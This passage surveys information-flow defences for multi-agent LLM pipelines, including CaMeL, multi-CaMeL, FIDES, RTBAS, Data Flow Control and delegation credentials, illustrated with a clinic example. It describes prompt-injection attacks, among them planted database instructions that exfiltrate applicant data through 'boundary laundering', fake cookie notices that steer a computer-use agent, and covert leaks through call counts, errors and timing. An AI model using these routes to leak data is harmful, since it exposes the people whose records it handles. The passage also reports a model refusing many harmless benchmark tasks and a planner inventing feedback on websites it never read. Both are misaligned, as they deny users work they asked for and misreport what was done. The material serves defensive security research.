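FIDES and CaMeL redesign the agent so that its planner reads less. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary agent and tries to identify which parts of its context matter for the next step.

Suppose the intake agent has read the patient's name, preferred times and diagnosis, and is about to write to the scheduling agent. RTBAS first runs a screener, which picks out only the name and times as relevant. It joins their two labels and removes from the context anything with a more restrictive label, including the diagnosis. The agent then writes its message from what remains. The message goes through because the scheduling agent may receive the name and the times. If the joined label had ruled out the scheduling agent, RTBAS would have asked the user whether to send it.

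Removing the data that the screener judges irrelevant makes its mistakes safer. If the screener wrongly treats the diagnosis as irrelevant, the agent may do the job badly without it, but can't leak it. If the screener wrongly treats the diagnosis as relevant, the message gets a label that is too restrictive and the user gets a needless question. A system that let the model read everything and only guessed which labels to apply would leak whenever the guess was wrong.

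Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a language model that names the relevant parts. The other is a trained classifier that interprets attention scores from a small open model. These scores measure how strongly each part of a text affects the model's output. They compared the resulting labels with hand-written ones for tool calls in 37 privacy scenarios. The language model produced exactly the right label 70.0% of the time and the attention method 57.3%. The safe default, which assumes that every call used all the private data in view, was right 56.7% of the time, so the attention method barely improved on it by this measure.

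In the same scenarios, asking the user to confirm every call produced unnecessary confirmation prompts in 29.7% of cases, compared with 8.1% for RTBAS with the language-model screener. But in 10.8% of cases, RTBAS didn't prompt the user when it should have. Instead, it continued with the private data removed, for example trying to book a flight without the card number.

On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. Without an attack, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The abstract gives only the 2% loss measured under attack, when the unprotected agent also gets distracted from its tasks. The losses were worst on Slack tasks, many of which involve reading an outside website and acting on its contents. RTBAS with the language-model screener completed only 22% of the Slack tasks. The test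 setup refused every suspicious call, so a user willing to approve some of them would have completed more tasks. Both screeners roughly doubled running time and token use.

### Data Flow Control: rules about how a result was made

Some rules depend on how a result combines its inputs, which a simple label doesn't record. Suppose a clinic manager uses an agent to publish the number of appointments for each diagnosis. Every diagnosis is labeled restricted, so joining the labels makes every total restricted, even one that covers 500 patients. The clinic wants to release large totals and withhold those that could identify someone.

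Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, enforce such rules inside the database, where the software can determine exactly which rows contributed to each result. They use provenance polynomials, which are formulas that describe how the database derived a row. If a row combines patient record a₁ with two appointments, b₁ and b₂, its provenance is

a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂

Multiplication means the database joined two rows, and addition means it merged alternatives into one result. A rule can then restrict how a result may be derived. One example rule requires every row released to a public user to draw on at least three people's data, and drops the rows that don't.

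Data Flow Control rewrites the agent's query so that the database checks the rule while computing the answer, which avoids recording the full provenance of every result. For the manager's request, the rewritten query counts the distinct patients behind each total and removes any total based on fewer than three. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that develops the system, reported in June 2026 that a query that took 100 milliseconds without a rule took 100.11 with one, whereas recording provenance can slow a query a hundredfold or more.

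DAPLab's main example is an agent that turns receipts into tax deductions. US law allows only half the cost of a meal to be deducted, so a rule checks the receipt behind each new expense and removes any meal claimed at more than 50%. An access restriction can't enforce this limit because the agent has to read every receipt. A second rule requires each expense to derive from a real receipt, which stops the agent from inventing expenses.

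DAPLab also asked two recent models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model, to check the meal rule. Each setting had ten queries, half of which broke the rule. Neither model scored above 50%, and GPT-5.5 reached that score by rejecting every query. This was a small test of one rule, run by the developers of a competing method. Still, the models received only the rule, the query and its results, which don't show which receipt led to which expense.

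Data Flow Control protects data only while the database is processing it. Once the intake agent has read a diagnosis, no rule in the database restricts what the agent writes to the scheduling agent. The rules also fail to follow rows that an agent saves in an intermediate table and copies onward later. DAPLab plans to extend the system to tool calls and to work that takes several turns. For now, the clinic could use it for statistics and record-keeping but would need something like FIDES or CaMeL for messages.

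### What the software has to take on trust

Like a rule engine, each of these systems depends on inputs that someone has to get right.

| System | Labels at the source | What tools do | When restrictions may be relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Label on each field a tool returns | Which data each tool reads and changes | Which short answers from untrusted text may influence an action |
| CaMeL | Origin and permitted readers of each value | How each tool passes data on | A separate policy for each tool |
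| RTBAS | Label on each part of the context | The most restricted data each tool may handle | The user's confirmation |
| Data Flow Control | Columns and flags in the database | Every query passes through the rewriter | Conditions such as a minimum number of patients |

Wrong source labels are hard to notice because every later step works as designed. In one of Zhong and colleagues' test cases, text was labeled trusted because the user had written it, so RTBAS didn't track the possible injection it contained. The clinic's software would likewise deliver the patient's remark about dialysis in the preferred-times field, because the field's label lets the scheduling agent read it.

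Developers often have to infer labels from where data is stored. Costa and colleagues take an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though someone may have shared the email more widely. Microsoft describes labelling files in private code repositories as trusted and those in public ones as untrusted. This is a sensible default, but an employee can paste text from a public website into a private file, and the text is then labelled trusted.

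Data can also lose its label when a tool stores it and returns it later. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging service in which one tool may send private data and another returns sent messages as public. An agent could send the user a private message, read it back, and then pass it on freely. The same would happen with the clinic's calendar if one agent wrote a restricted note in it and another read the note without its label.

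Someone therefore has to describe every tool accurately. Microsoft's experimental gateway adds labels to existing tools, but a developer has to specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft also suggests deriving cautious labels from the descriptions that tools already publish, for example by treating results from the open web as untrusted. This saves work but relies on the published descriptions being accurate. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't protect against false ones.

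Letting a fallible detector lift a restriction can turn a firm guarantee into a statistical one. Summers and colleagues propose a rule against prompt injection that lets an agent read only rows flagged as sanitised. The database enforces the rule exactly, but if a filter misses a hostile instruction and flags the row as sanitised, the agent will read the instruction. Costa and colleagues mention a similar option, in which an injection detector upgrades a document from untrusted to trusted, and warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees.

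Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a model for part of this decision but limit what can influence it. Their system, FLOWSEAL, labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. To check whether a draft reveals a protected record, it uses a separate model that sees the record and the draft but not the agent's conversation, so an outsider's arguments for disclosure don't reach that model directly. In one attack, the outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and FLOWSEAL cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items still leaked.

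## Do the guarantees hold when one protected agent calls another?

CaMeL and FIDES protect a single agent whose instructions come from a trusted user. In a pipeline, most agents get their instructions from another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that running CaMeL in every agent does not make a pipeline secure, because text that one agent correctly treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions.

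The pipelines studied are tree-shaped. The orchestrator at the top receives the user's request and calls other agents as if they were tools. Those agents may call others in turn, and each agent treats its caller as its user.

### How untrusted data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results the tools might return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A tool's result may determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The definition also applies to a whole pipeline, whose plan covers the tool calls of all its agents.

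In the researchers' main example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The orchestrator can call a database agent and a notification agent, which can send both Slack messages and emails. All three agents run CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The researchers planted an injection in the database with instructions to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

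| Step | Where the database text is | Which planner reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The database agent fetches the records | A variable in the database agent's program | None |
| The orchestrator receives the records | A variable in the orchestrator's program | None |
| The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises them | Another variable in the same program | None |
| The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent | The notification agent's instructions | The notification agent's planner |

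The first two agents followed the same plans with and without the injection. With the injection, the notification agent's plan had an extra step, in which the agent emailed the applicants' details to the outside address after sending Julie the summary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering". CaMeL worked as designed inside every agent. The notification agent's planner is supposed to read instructions from its user, which in this case was the orchestrator.

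The orchestrator's interpreter still had a record that the summary came from the database, so a policy blocking untrusted text in requests to other agents would have stopped the attack. It would also have stopped the task, because the summary could reach the notification agent only through such a request.

The clinic would have the same problem if the intake agent's program copied the reason for a visit from a referral letter into a request to the scheduling agent.

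Protecting each agent separately still blocks attacks that must take over the agent that reads the hostile data. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirmed this in five trials of an earlier attack, OMNI-LEAK.

### Which pipelines can fail this way

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that no tree of two or more agents has control-flow integrity as a whole if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

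The proof assumes that agents are flexible in two ways (the "expressivity assumption"). Here, "tool" includes any agent the caller can call.

1. For every tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
2. For every pair of tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. The two can be the same tool.

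Let A be an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data. The tree has at least two agents, so A has an agent above or below it.

Suppose agent B is below agent A. By the second part of the assumption, some instruction makes A call the untrusted tool and then send B a request that depends on the result. B bases its plan on that request, so the plan depends on untrusted data.

If A instead has a parent P, the first part provides a request that makes A call the untrusted tool and return the result to P. The second part provides an instruction that makes P send A this request, then a second request that depends on the answer. A's plan for the second request therefore depends on untrusted data. This could happen at the clinic if the intake agent asked a letter-reading agent what a letter said, then quoted the answer in a follow-up question to the same agent.

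This worst-case result shows that at least one instruction breaks the property, but not how common such instructions are. A clinic that only books appointments, for example, might never give one.

The result is also less worrying where agents exchange only values from a fixed set. If the insurance agent can tell the scheduling agent only "covered" or "not covered", a developer can write both resulting plans before the run. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count a choice between prewritten plans as a violation. If the agents exchange free text, a developer can't list all the possible instructions beforehand.

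### Separate channels for instructions and data

To prevent boundary laundering, Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, which splits each agent-to-agent request into a message in ordinary language and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message as its instruction but can't see the contents of the variables.

Suppose a referral letter asks for an appointment in a particular week. With multi-CaMeL, the clinic's agents would handle it as follows.

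1. The intake agent's program fetches the letter and has the quarantined model extract the week. The interpreter records that the value came from the letter.
2. The program calls the scheduling agent with the message "Book the first free slot in the requested week" and puts the extracted value in a variable.
3. The interpreter checks whether any part of the message depends on a tool's output. If it does, the interpreter refuses the call.
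4. The scheduling agent's planner reads the message and writes a program that retrieves the variable, looks for a slot and books it.
5. The scheduling agent's interpreter runs that program. The extracted week still carries the record of its origin, so a policy on the booking tool can take that into account.

A hostile letter could make the extracted value wrong or useless, and the booking might then fail. But the scheduling agent's planner never reads the value, so the letter can't make the agent cancel other appointments or contact anyone.

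Peters-Gill and colleagues also tell the planners to put all tool output in the variables, but the interpreter enforces the separation even if a planner ignores the instruction. The separation applies even to output from the clinic's own database, so the intake agent can't put an appointment time from the calendar directly into its message, even though the clinic trusts the calendar.

The argument for the guarantee starts with the orchestrator's plan, which depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Each message to another agent is part of that plan, so the receiving agent's plan also depends only on trusted information. Replacing every call to an agent with that agent's plan, including nested calls, gives one plan for the whole pipeline. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's branches run. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency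 on a tool's output, but the current interpreter misses some.

### Attacks that still succeeded

To measure the difference, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for pipelines. In each setting (office work, banking, Slack and travel), they divided the tools among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. They paired each ordinary task with each attack goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacked tasks, and ran all of them for every model and level of protection.

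| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The unprotected average comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model.

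Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL in each agent. The remaining 0.5% and 0.4% are five successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 4,745 runs across all five models. All nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator copied text from a hostile page into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent an unwanted link to a third person.

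Nine attacks are too few to show how much multi-CaMeL would help against an attacker who targeted the handover between agents. MultiAgentDojo takes its attack goals from a benchmark for single agents, so it probably understates that risk. The better reason to use multi-CaMeL is the argument that its design prevents the whole class of attack, provided the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly.

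### Protecting the plan doesn't protect the secrets

Peters-Gill and colleagues configured none of CaMeL's usual policies on where data may go, so the 0.0% doesn't show that multi-CaMeL kept anything confidential. They reasoned that a control-flow integrity failure was enough to show that CaMeL's guarantees don't extend to pipelines, and that any choice of policies would have affected the results.

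At the clinic, the same configuration would let the intake agent's program put a diagnosis in a variable for the scheduling agent, whose program could then copy the diagnosis into the calendar. This would break the clinic's policy even without an attacker or any change to a plan. A false email address in a letter could also redirect a message, because no policy would check the recipient.

When a value passes to another agent, Multi-CaMeL sends along the record of its sources and permitted readers, which a confidentiality policy would need. The clinic could therefore have the scheduling agent's interpreter block any calendar entry that contains a diagnosis. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that enforcing a policy in every agent would enforce it throughout the pipeline, but they didn't test this.

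### The cost in completed tasks

To measure how CaMeL and multi-CaMeL affect ordinary work, Peters-Gill and colleagues used MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

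| Model | AssetOpsBench: none / individual / multi | MultiAgentDojo: none / individual / multi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% / 82.1% / 79.5% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% / 67.0% / 67.9% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% / 64.3% / 48.2% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% / 55.4% / 50.9% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% / 20.5% / 26.8% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

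On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the first drop averaged 13.4 points and the second 0.85.

The additional 3.2 points is an average of very different results. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with individual CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 6.3 points higher. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for the two kinds of protection overlap for every model, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of runs are independent, GPT-4.1's drop is about 2.5 times its standard error.

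Multi-CaMeL added a larger loss on MultiAgentDojo than on AssetOpsBench. Averaged across the table's rows, scores fell 23.5 points with individual CaMeL and a further 8.7 with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 lost 7.2 points from adding multi-CaMeL, so the small additional loss for strong models on AssetOpsBench may not carry over to other tasks.

Claude Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because the model often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues report 52 refusals among the 97 tasks. These are probably the tasks it refused in at least one of the three configurations, since it completed 67 of the 97 without CaMeL. Of the remaining 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of protection.

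Most failures happened because a planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool if a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner anticipated the problem. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one. The caller's program could no longer change, so it used the wrong data. Similarly, the clinic's scheduling agent might offer a slot in another week, and the intake agent's program would confirm it unless the planner had included a check.

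A completed task can also be done badly. In one run of the website task with multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro's planner wrote the feedback itself, praising the design and content of pages it had never read. The attack failed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the two people received invented comments on their websites.

### Pipelines that aren't trees

The clinic's pipeline isn't quite a tree, because its insurance agent writes directly to the scheduling agent. The clinic could route the insurance agent's answer through the intake agent instead. The insurance agent would return "covered" or "not covered" as a variable, and the intake agent would pass it to the scheduling agent with the message "Keep the slot if the visit is covered, otherwise release it". The scheduling agent would include both branches in its plan before retrieving the answer.

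Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that when several agents call the same agent, each new caller could start a fresh session. The shared agent would have to forget its earlier conversations, because they may contain untrusted text that its planner would otherwise read.

They leave open how to protect agents that communicate as equals, through message queues or in loops. Such a system may have no orchestrator whose plan everything else follows, and no clear call at which to separate the message from the variables. They propose that information should never become more trusted by passing from one agent to another, but they haven't proved that a design for these systems can guarantee this.

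Shared memory is a common example. Suppose the intake agent saves a note based on a referral letter, and the scheduling agent reads it the next day. Neither agent calls the other, so multi-CaMeL's check on messages never runs. As in SPA, the note's label has to last between runs. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a planner finishes a run, so FIDES alone can't protect the note. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry, and a developer could run FIDES on top of it.

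Labels on memory entries still depend on software detecting when one entry has influenced another. NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026), is designed to detect influence that persists after an agent has reworded a text or used it only to make a decision. It detected more flows than a FIDES-style baseline in a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint analyzes records of completed runs, so it could help the clinic discover how a diagnosis reached the scheduling agent but couldn't stop the diagnosis from getting there.

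Zhou and Zhang describe SafeFlow, which does act during a run and carries risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and the agents' internal states. A model assigns the labels, and fixed rules then use them. SafeFlow can therefore cover less orderly pipelines than multi-CaMeL, but the model can assign a wrong label.

### Agents that someone else runs

Multi-CaMeL also requires every agent to use its interpreter. The clinic can't impose this on the insurer, which may run its own agent on its own servers. The clinic's labels have no effect there, and even if the clinic separates instructions from data in its requests, the insurer's software may combine them again.

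The clinic can still check data before sending it and label the insurer's replies as untrusted and restricted. These measures protect the clinic's agents from the reply, but can't stop the insurer's agent from forwarding the diagnosis to someone else.

Zhou and Zhang suggest ways to learn more about a service whose code isn't available, such as running it in a sandbox, tracking the data it sends out and checking what it returns. Trial runs with invented patients might reveal some unwanted effects, but the service could behave differently later. If it runs on the insurer's servers, the clinic also can't see where it sends data next.

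### Credentials that can only lose permissions

When one agent delegates work to another, it has to give that agent some authority. The simplest method is to pass on its own credential, but this gives the second agent all of the first agent's permissions. A delegation credential limits what the recipient may do.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building pipelines, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None restricts a delegated agent's authority by default, so developers have to set the limits themselves. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' permissions, but anyone can check the default settings they describe.

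Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its access rules, published as *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. If a developer uses authorisation over the web, the agent presents a token, a digital credential that lists broad permissions called scopes. Each token must name the server it is for, and servers must reject tokens meant for any other server. A token for the clinic's calendar therefore can't be used to open its patient database.

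Scopes can grow during a task. If a token lacks a permission the agent needs, the agent's software can request a new token that has both the earlier scopes and the additional ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that long tasks may need more privileges as new information becomes available. But an agent that needed permission to edit records only briefly may keep it for the rest of the task.

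Dantuluri and Sundi found that MCP neither requires permissions to narrow at each handover nor records the chain of agents through which authority passed. Zhou and Zhang describe the permissions in A2A, a standard for communication between agents, as similarly coarse. Both standards can establish that the scheduling agent may use the calendar, but they don't track whether the text the agent writes there came from a diagnosis.

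Some tokens let each agent remove permissions before passing the token on, but never add any. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) builds on Macaroons, an existing design of this kind. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a signature that depends on all of them. The signature uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

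Suppose the clinic's identity service issues a token for request 123. The intake agent limits it to the insurance service, and the insurance agent then limits it to checking cover before giving it to a helper. The signatures are

s₀ = HMAC(root secret, "request 123")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "insurance service only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "cover checks only")

The helper receives the three texts and s₂. To remove the last restriction, it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. It can add another restriction by using s₂ as the next key. When the helper uses the token, the identity service recalculates the signatures from its root secret to check that nobody has removed or altered a restriction.

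Agents can do this narrowing without contacting the identity service. In tests, Veski and colleagues found it 30 times faster than OAuth Token Exchange, an established method that requests a new token from a central server at each handover. Their system chooses the initial permissions with a small language model, which matches the user's request to a catalogue of more than 3,100 operations. It found all the necessary permissions about 90% of the time. The signatures can stop an agent from exceeding the chosen permissions, but can't correct a poor choice.

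Narrow tokens greatly reduce what a compromised agent can reach. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 handovers in a system with 8,100 possible actions. An agent with its caller's full credential could perform all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. These figures largely reflect the setup, because the researchers specified how little each task needed. In practice, someone has to work out those needs for every handover.

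### Authority to send, and what gets sent

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds data labels to this kind of credential. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, which labels and operations it covers, where data may go, and how many more times the holder may delegate. When an agent delegates, the new grant can't exceed the old one in any of these respects. If the user cancels the task, all the grants derived from it stop working.

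Labels alone don't provide that last protection. If a patient cancels a booking while the insurance agent is still working, the diagnosis may have a label that allows it to go to the insurer, but the agent no longer has a reason to send it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five such cases. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five transmissions, while DelegateGuard blocked them.

DelegateGuard doesn't inspect the content of what an agent sends. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any system whose decisions ignore the content and amount of data has a gap. Suppose such a system permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read. It must also permit a message containing a secret if the sender, purpose, operation, destination and declared labels are the same, because it can't tell the two messages apart.

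The proof matters most when an agent can declare its own labels. In some of the DelegateGuard tests, a compromised agent moved secret text while claiming that the text had no restricted label. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't rely on such claims because it derives the label from the program that produced the text.

The gap appeared in a test of 45 attacked workflows with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. DelegateGuard cut the number that leaked from 38 to nine. Those nine were all the attacked code reviews in the test. The agent had permission to post public comments in these reviews.

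The protection also depends on the first grant. In another test, Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, and 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Later grants could only narrow the permissions, but the first grant already allowed that address.

Narrowing each token separately may not preserve a limit on the whole task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two others and gives each permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two. To prevent this, both agents must draw on a shared allowance, and the software must check and reserve the remaining amount in a single step so that they can't both use the same allowance.

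## How does information get past a boundary that tracks labels?

A label check examines the values in a call, but an observer can also learn from whether the call happened, which of several calls the program made, or how long it took. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described the general difficulty of letting someone else's program work on private data while ensuring that it reveals nothing to anyone but its caller. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it could vary how heavily it uses a shared computer while another program measures the load. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this, which nobody designed for communication.

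The clinic's insurance agent poses a confinement problem because it uses the diagnosis but is allowed to tell the scheduling agent only whether the insurer will pay.

### The branch that didn't run

If a program sends a public message only when a patient is on dialysis, the message reveals the diagnosis whatever it contains. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. CaMeL catches the simple case by labeling the branch. When a condition depends on a secret, the interpreter treats every call inside that branch as secret and refuses to send the message.

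But a branch can also change a variable, and CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change happens. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use an example from the 1970s to show how this leaks a secret. In a clinic version, A and B are public variables that both start as "yes".

| Line of the program | Patient on dialysis | Patient not on dialysis |
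|---|---|---|
| If the patient is on dialysis, set A to "no" | A becomes "no", labelled secret | Skipped, so A stays "yes", labelled public |
| If A is "yes", set B to "no" | Skipped, so B stays "yes", labelled public | B becomes "no", labelled public |
| If B is "yes", send a message | The message goes out | No message |

In both cases, B matches the secret but has a public label, so the interpreter allows the message. A tracker that follows only the lines that run misses this leak because it doesn't update a variable's label when a skipped line leaves the variable unchanged, even though the lack of change reveals the secret.

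The known fix is a rule called "no high upgrade", which stops the program when code in a secret branch tries to change a public variable. For the dialysis patient, the program above would stop at its first line. A program that legitimately needs to change a variable in a secret branch has to label it secret from the start, so that the label doesn't depend on which branch runs.

Garby and colleagues apply the same rule to conversations with a model. If a program adds a note to a public conversation only for dialysis patients, a missing note reveals that the patient is not on dialysis, so their interpreter blocks the program from adding one. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string. That gap would matter for multi-CaMeL, which relies on the interpreter to recognise tool output in messages between agents.

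### Learning from failed attempts

When a CaMeL plan fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another attempt. This retry loop has no labels, but it still receives information about whether a policy blocked the last attempt, and that can depend on a secret.

One such outcome reveals at most one bit, which most information-flow systems allow. But the loop can repeat the test with a different question each time, and 20 attempts at one bit each are enough to pick one record out of about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee.

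Their repair puts the loop inside the program that the interpreter tracks. But a failure caused by untrusted data then makes the next plan untrusted too, so the agent can no longer call tools that require trusted input. Their agent, RANDORI, avoids this by writing and correcting its plan in an artificial environment whose replies are all trusted, and only then running the plan on real data. Information-flow errors don't appear in the artificial environment, so a plan that worked there can still fail on real data.

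### Counts, errors and delays

If the insurance agent sends the insurer one request for each of a patient's conditions, anyone who can see the number of requests learns how many conditions the patient has, even if the log contains no medical text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes this signal and two others that CaMeL's labels don't stop. An error that occurs only for certain patients reveals one bit per run, and a task that takes longer for some patients reveals information through the delay.

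| Signal | Proposed repair | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Limit the number of repetitions, or combine the calls into one bulk request | Long jobs stop early, or the outside service has to accept bulk requests |
| Errors | Return success and failure in the same form, after the same steps | The program does unnecessary work |
| Timing | Make every run last as long as the slowest one | Fast runs become slow |

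The last column follows from how the repairs work. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, didn't measure the overhead of any of them. Padding could add long delays. If 95 of every 100 cover checks take two seconds and the other five take 30, padding them all to 30 seconds raises the average wait from 3.4 seconds to 30. Batching also needs some padding, because a bulk request with six conditions is longer than one with two.

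Tallam and Miller also suggest switching CaMeL into a stricter mode whenever a secret controls how many times a loop runs. In that mode, calls that change something need the user's confirmation or don't run at all. But their example of a leaking loop only fetches a page repeatedly, so a rule about changes probably wouldn't stop it.

### Steering a plan without adding to it

Under Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity, untrusted data can determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for an attack that exploits this.

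Researchers have adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. As usual in CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan in advance. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model answers questions such as where a button is or whether a login page is open. These plans need far more branches than plans for ordinary tools because the screen could be in so many states. They averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and 24.2 of those depended on a model's reading of the screen, compared with 1.9. An attacker can try to influence any of these readings.

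The main attack put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Browsing plans routinely include a step to find and accept cookie notices, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked on it, which took it to the attacker's page. The attack worked without adding anything to the plan because that step applied to any cookie button on the screen, with no way to tell whose notice it was.

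Foerster and colleagues tried two checks on the vision model's answers. The first compared the answers with the page's underlying structure. The second did this too, and also used a model from a different developer to examine the screenshot.

| Check | Type of advertisement | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Image with a link | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and second model | Advertiser's own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

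These samples are tiny, and each check faced a different type of advertisement, so the rows don't show which check is better. Some attacks also failed for an unrelated reason, because the plan looked for a real button and an image doesn't contain one. In a separate demonstration, Foerster and colleagues altered a banner's pixels so that a small open vision model clicked the wrong link and gave a plausible reason, and both checks accepted the answer.

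With isolation alone, the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and adding the stronger check raised this to 6.57 times. The isolated agent was also less capable. It completed 31 of 109 tasks at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts, while an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had completed all 109.

A version based on FIDES had another problem because Foerster and colleagues had to let its planner read yes/no answers about the screen. With unlimited questions, the planner could eventually reconstruct everything on the screen, including any hostile text, so the researchers limited it to 15 actions, 70 calls in total and five uses of any one stored value.

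None of these tests used CaMeL's policies on where data may go. Foerster and colleagues argue that such policies are hard to write for clicks, since the same coordinates could mean "log in" on one page and "delete" on another. They are easier to write for the clinic's tools, which have named fields that a policy can check.

Checking the fields still isn't enough if a letter's contents determine whether the call happens. Suppose a plan sends the patient's record to another practice if the letter says the patient has moved there. A false letter can trigger the transfer, and every field in the call will look correct because the practice is real and in the clinic's directory. To prevent this, the interpreter has to apply the letter's untrusted label to the whole branch, and the transfer tool has to require a trusted decision. Genuine letters would then also need confirmation from the patient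 or staff.

The plan limits how much harm steering can do. Foerster and colleagues note that an attacker can send the agent to a hostile website with one misleading answer about a common screen element, whereas stealing data requires a plan that already includes a step that reads data and a step that sends data, and the attacker must corrupt both. Leaving unnecessary steps out of a plan therefore reduces the risk.

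A very general plan removes this protection. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL without its policies on a task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. An attack succeeded in two of these runs. By the definition above, control-flow integrity still held, because the planner had written every branch in advance.

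### The same secret in different words

If the intake agent writes that a patient "needs three long hospital visits a week", the scheduling agent can guess the diagnosis, but a filter that searches for the word "dialysis" will find nothing. Labels that cover a model's whole context catch this leak, but they also restrict messages that don't depend on the patient's record. A tool that could identify which inputs influenced a message would reduce these needless restrictions.

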